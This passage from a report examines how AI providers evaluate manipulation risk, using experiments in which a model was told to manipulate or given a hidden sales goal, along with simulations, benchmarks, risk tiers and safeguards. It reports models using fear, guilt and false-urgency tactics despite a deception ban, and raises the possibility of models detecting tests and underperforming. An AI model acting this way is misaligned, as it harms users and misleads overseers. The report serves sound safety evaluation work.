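- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person;
- making people doubt their own perception or memory;
- making false promises;
- pressing people to conform;
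- inventing urgency or scarcity.

At least one of these manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging an outside group. A business that gives the model something to promote could therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

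But the results of the policy experiments barely changed when the model used these tactics about three and a half times as often. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings. None of the tactics was clearly linked to what people did afterwards.

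These links don't show which tactics work. The model might have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Researchers would have to assign individual tactics at random to find out which ones work.

The counts are also uncertain because another language model did the counting. It matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with ordinary people on only 57% of a harder set. On the few hard examples that experts also labelled, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below chance. If experts and the public can't agree on whether a reply appeals to guilt, a provider can't report its model's rate of manipulation very precisely.

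### Differences between countries

On every measure and subject, results differed between at least two of the three countries: India, the UK and the US. Most of the differences were between India and the other two, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to commit money or take some other action, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing beliefs. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

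Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a provider can't assume that results from one country apply to another. This is probably right, but their test doesn't establish it, because it combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards. Participants in India may have been readier to donate regardless of which group they were in. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. A better test would compare the gap between the AI and card groups across countries.

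This matters for an EU provider because none of the three countries is in the EU. The broker's customers might be Polish or Portuguese and talk to the app in their own language.

### What the experiments leave out

The researchers measured the effects straight after one conversation, so the experiments can't show how long the effects last or what happens when a customer uses the app every week for a year.

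The experiments also provide little evidence about undetected influence. Participants rated how balanced the chatbot had been, and in the policy experiments the model told to manipulate scored 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the one with only a hidden goal. The small gap suggests that people didn't find the tactics very objectionable. But nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how well people recognised that the AI had an aim. The researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window, to stop them finding out that the organisations were invented, whereas the broker's real customers could look up the fund's fees or ask a friend.

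The experiments fit the scenario with the broker's app and, to some extent, a provider's own chatbot. They don't cover agents or posts that a model writes for someone else to publish. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes plans to study agents, audio, video and images. Google DeepMind is also considering how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible.

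Researchers can't ethically persuade people to lose their savings, so they experiment with small stakes, such as a $1 bonus, and have to guess how far the results carry over. People might be harder to manipulate when their pension is at stake because they are more careful, or easier to manipulate because they panic.

### Simulated users and benchmarks

A provider can avoid the ethical problem by having one model play the user while another tries to manipulate it. Simulation is also much cheaper than recruiting people, and it lets testers give the manipulating model more aggressive instructions. Akbulut and colleagues created simulated users who knew much or little about the subject and who tended either to accept or to resist advice.

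The simulations exaggerated how often the model manipulates people. When it was told to manipulate, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, more than double the rate with real people. When it was given only a hidden goal, the rate was 22.3% with simulated users and 8.8% with real people. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how simulated users behave. When they asked the model only to help the user decide, the simulated rate fell to 1.9%, so the simulations ranked the instructions in the expected order. They are probably useful for checking whether a new version of a model manipulates more than the last one, but they can't establish how often it would manipulate the broker's customers or how many would buy the fund.

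Benchmarks with fixed tasks cost even less to run. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, while PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, which a benchmark without people can't measure. This is a strong objection to using benchmarks to estimate the damage, but a weaker one to using them for process harm, which doesn't depend on whether the manipulation works.

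Benchmarks also cover the Code's risks very unevenly. The 2025 study *Bench-2-CoP* sorted almost 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether models make things up, and none tested whether they could evade human oversight. Researchers have since published more benchmarks for manipulation and deception, including *CogManip* and *DecepEval*, so coverage has probably improved, but a provider could still run dozens of popular benchmarks and learn almost nothing about the broker's app.

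The three methods work best in sequence. A provider could use benchmarks on every version of a model, run simulations when something changes, and save human experiments for the versions it intends to release. The human experiments would then show whether the benchmark and simulation results reflect how the model actually affects people.

### Turning a result into a risk tier

The provider now has to decide whether its result is acceptable. Suppose it used the finance experiment and decided in advance that a model enters a higher risk tier if it at least quadruples the odds that people change their preferred fund.

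In the experiment, 327 people changed funds after talking to the model told to manipulate and 175 didn't, which gives odds of about 1.87. With the cards, 153 changed and 282 didn't, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4, so the model appears to be below the tier, but the plausible range runs from 2.6 to 4.5. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in testing, so a cautious provider would treat the tier as reached.

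The result also depends on the measure used. If the provider had looked at people who already preferred the promoted fund and moved much more money into it, the odds ratio would have been 4.8, well above the limit. The ratio would have been that high mainly because the cards rarely had this effect.

Neither figure measures harm. To judge whether its safeguards were good enough, the provider would still have to estimate how many brokers might misuse the model, how many customers they could reach, and how much those customers might lose.

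### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind manages severe risks through "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It added a level for manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could use it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if that use is reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

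Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this level exploratory. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to give itself time to respond before a later model reaches that level. If a model stays below every level in the framework, Google considers its risk acceptable for release.

The April 2026 version added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that helped many brokers mislead their customers might therefore cause a lot of damage without reaching any level in the framework.

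Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in ordinary use and when told to manipulate. The newer model was not clearly better at changing beliefs or behaviour, and the results were not close to the alert threshold.

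"Not clearly better" is weak reassurance because only 421 of the participants talked to a chatbot. If half of them talked to each model, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. A smaller improvement could still matter if millions of people used the model.

The increase in manipulative tactics also had little influence on the decision, because the framework is about harmful outcomes. Google DeepMind promised to monitor the increase and look for further safeguards. This response is consistent with the finding that using more manipulative tactics doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive. But a provider that considered manipulation wrong in itself would have had a reason to fix the problem before release.

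Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the February 2026 model had a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with the cards, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. If 35% of people changed their minds after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 66% did so after talking to the model. The model card says this is below the alert threshold but doesn't state the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an alert would have been triggered by the 4.8 that Gemini 3 Pro later reached on one measure in the larger set of experiments. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release, thezvi complains that Google ran its safety tests but published only a quick summary of the results.

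Google has since assessed a newer model in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's chapter on weapons includes a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The same concern applies to manipulation, because a model that can tell a test from a real conversation might use fewer manipulative tactics in the test. The provider would then underestimate how often and how well it manipulates.

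### How other developers treat the risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models, but the company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on severe risks that meet certain conditions, such as being measurable and causing immediate or irreversible harm. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

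There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion in its own framework. Persuasion usually works slowly, and a company can investigate a propaganda campaign while it is going on, whereas a virus released from a laboratory would leave no time for this. But investigations after a model's release can't replace testing before it, and the Code requires signatories to assess manipulation in advance. OpenAI signed the Code three months after the change, so it has to do that assessment regardless of what its own framework tracks.

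Anthropic's 2025 policy also had no threshold for manipulation. Its formal thresholds covered weapons and AI that could automate AI research. The company had said earlier that it didn't think persuasion was understood well enough to include in its commitments.

xAI does include the risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as one of three "dual-use" capabilities, together with weapons and cybersecurity. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. It placed most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone" for this risk, meaning that they had crossed an early-warning line but not the line for unacceptable risk.

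Google found no alert for its models, while Shanghai AI Lab issued an early warning for most models. This difference may be due more to where the two organisations set their thresholds than to the models themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 developers that had published such policies in 2025, and nothing obliges them to use the same experiments or tiers. Until they do, nobody can compare a "low" risk of manipulation at one company with a "low" risk at another. The AI Office could make results easier to compare by asking signatories to run one common experiment alongside their own.

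### Whether safeguards work

The Frontier Safety Framework lists possible safeguards for models that reach a critical level, including further training, monitoring, action against accounts, identity checks and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Google hasn't announced that any model has reached the critical level for manipulation, so we don't know how well these safeguards would work against it.

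The most direct safeguard is to train models to refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests of how often models try to persuade people when asked. In August 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always tried when the subject was a controversial issue or a conspiracy theory, and less often when it was plainly harmful. In later tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, while Google's had become worse. These results, and GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, suggest that providers can reduce such attempts, but that a new version can undo the progress.

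Refusal training works best when the request looks harmful, but a broker's instruction to recommend a particular fund looks like ordinary marketing. When Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, it used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies despite an explicit ban on deception.

Providers could also monitor conversations for manipulation, but false alarms would be a serious problem. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to count manipulative tactics did well on clear examples, but its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of innocent replies. At that rate, if one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. A provider could do better by looking for accounts with many flags, since the broker's app would use the same tactics in thousands of conversations. OpenAI has found propaganda networks by investigating accounts, but we can't tell from these cases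 how many networks it missed.

Usage policies give a provider grounds to close the broker's account, but the provider still has to detect the broker. The policies also have little effect once anyone can download a model and run it privately.

Limiting what a chatbot remembers, or which personal data it may use, would probably not make it much less persuasive on average, because tailoring added little in most experiments. Such limits might still protect people who are unusually easy to exploit. But in the airline experiment by Jiang and colleagues, customers revealed their money troubles in the same message as their question, so deleting older conversations wouldn't have helped them.

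Evidence from real use could fill some of these gaps. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how such evidence could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A provider might notice, for example, that customers of one app switched to the same fund unusually often.

A more direct method would be to repeat the human experiments with and without each safeguard. King notes that Google DeepMind's experiments measured the ability to manipulate and weren't designed to test safeguards. In the broker's case, the provider could give the model the same hidden goal with and without the safeguard and compare how many people changed funds. The test should also include customers for whom the risky fund is a sensible choice, to check that the safeguard doesn't stop the model from giving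 them good advice.
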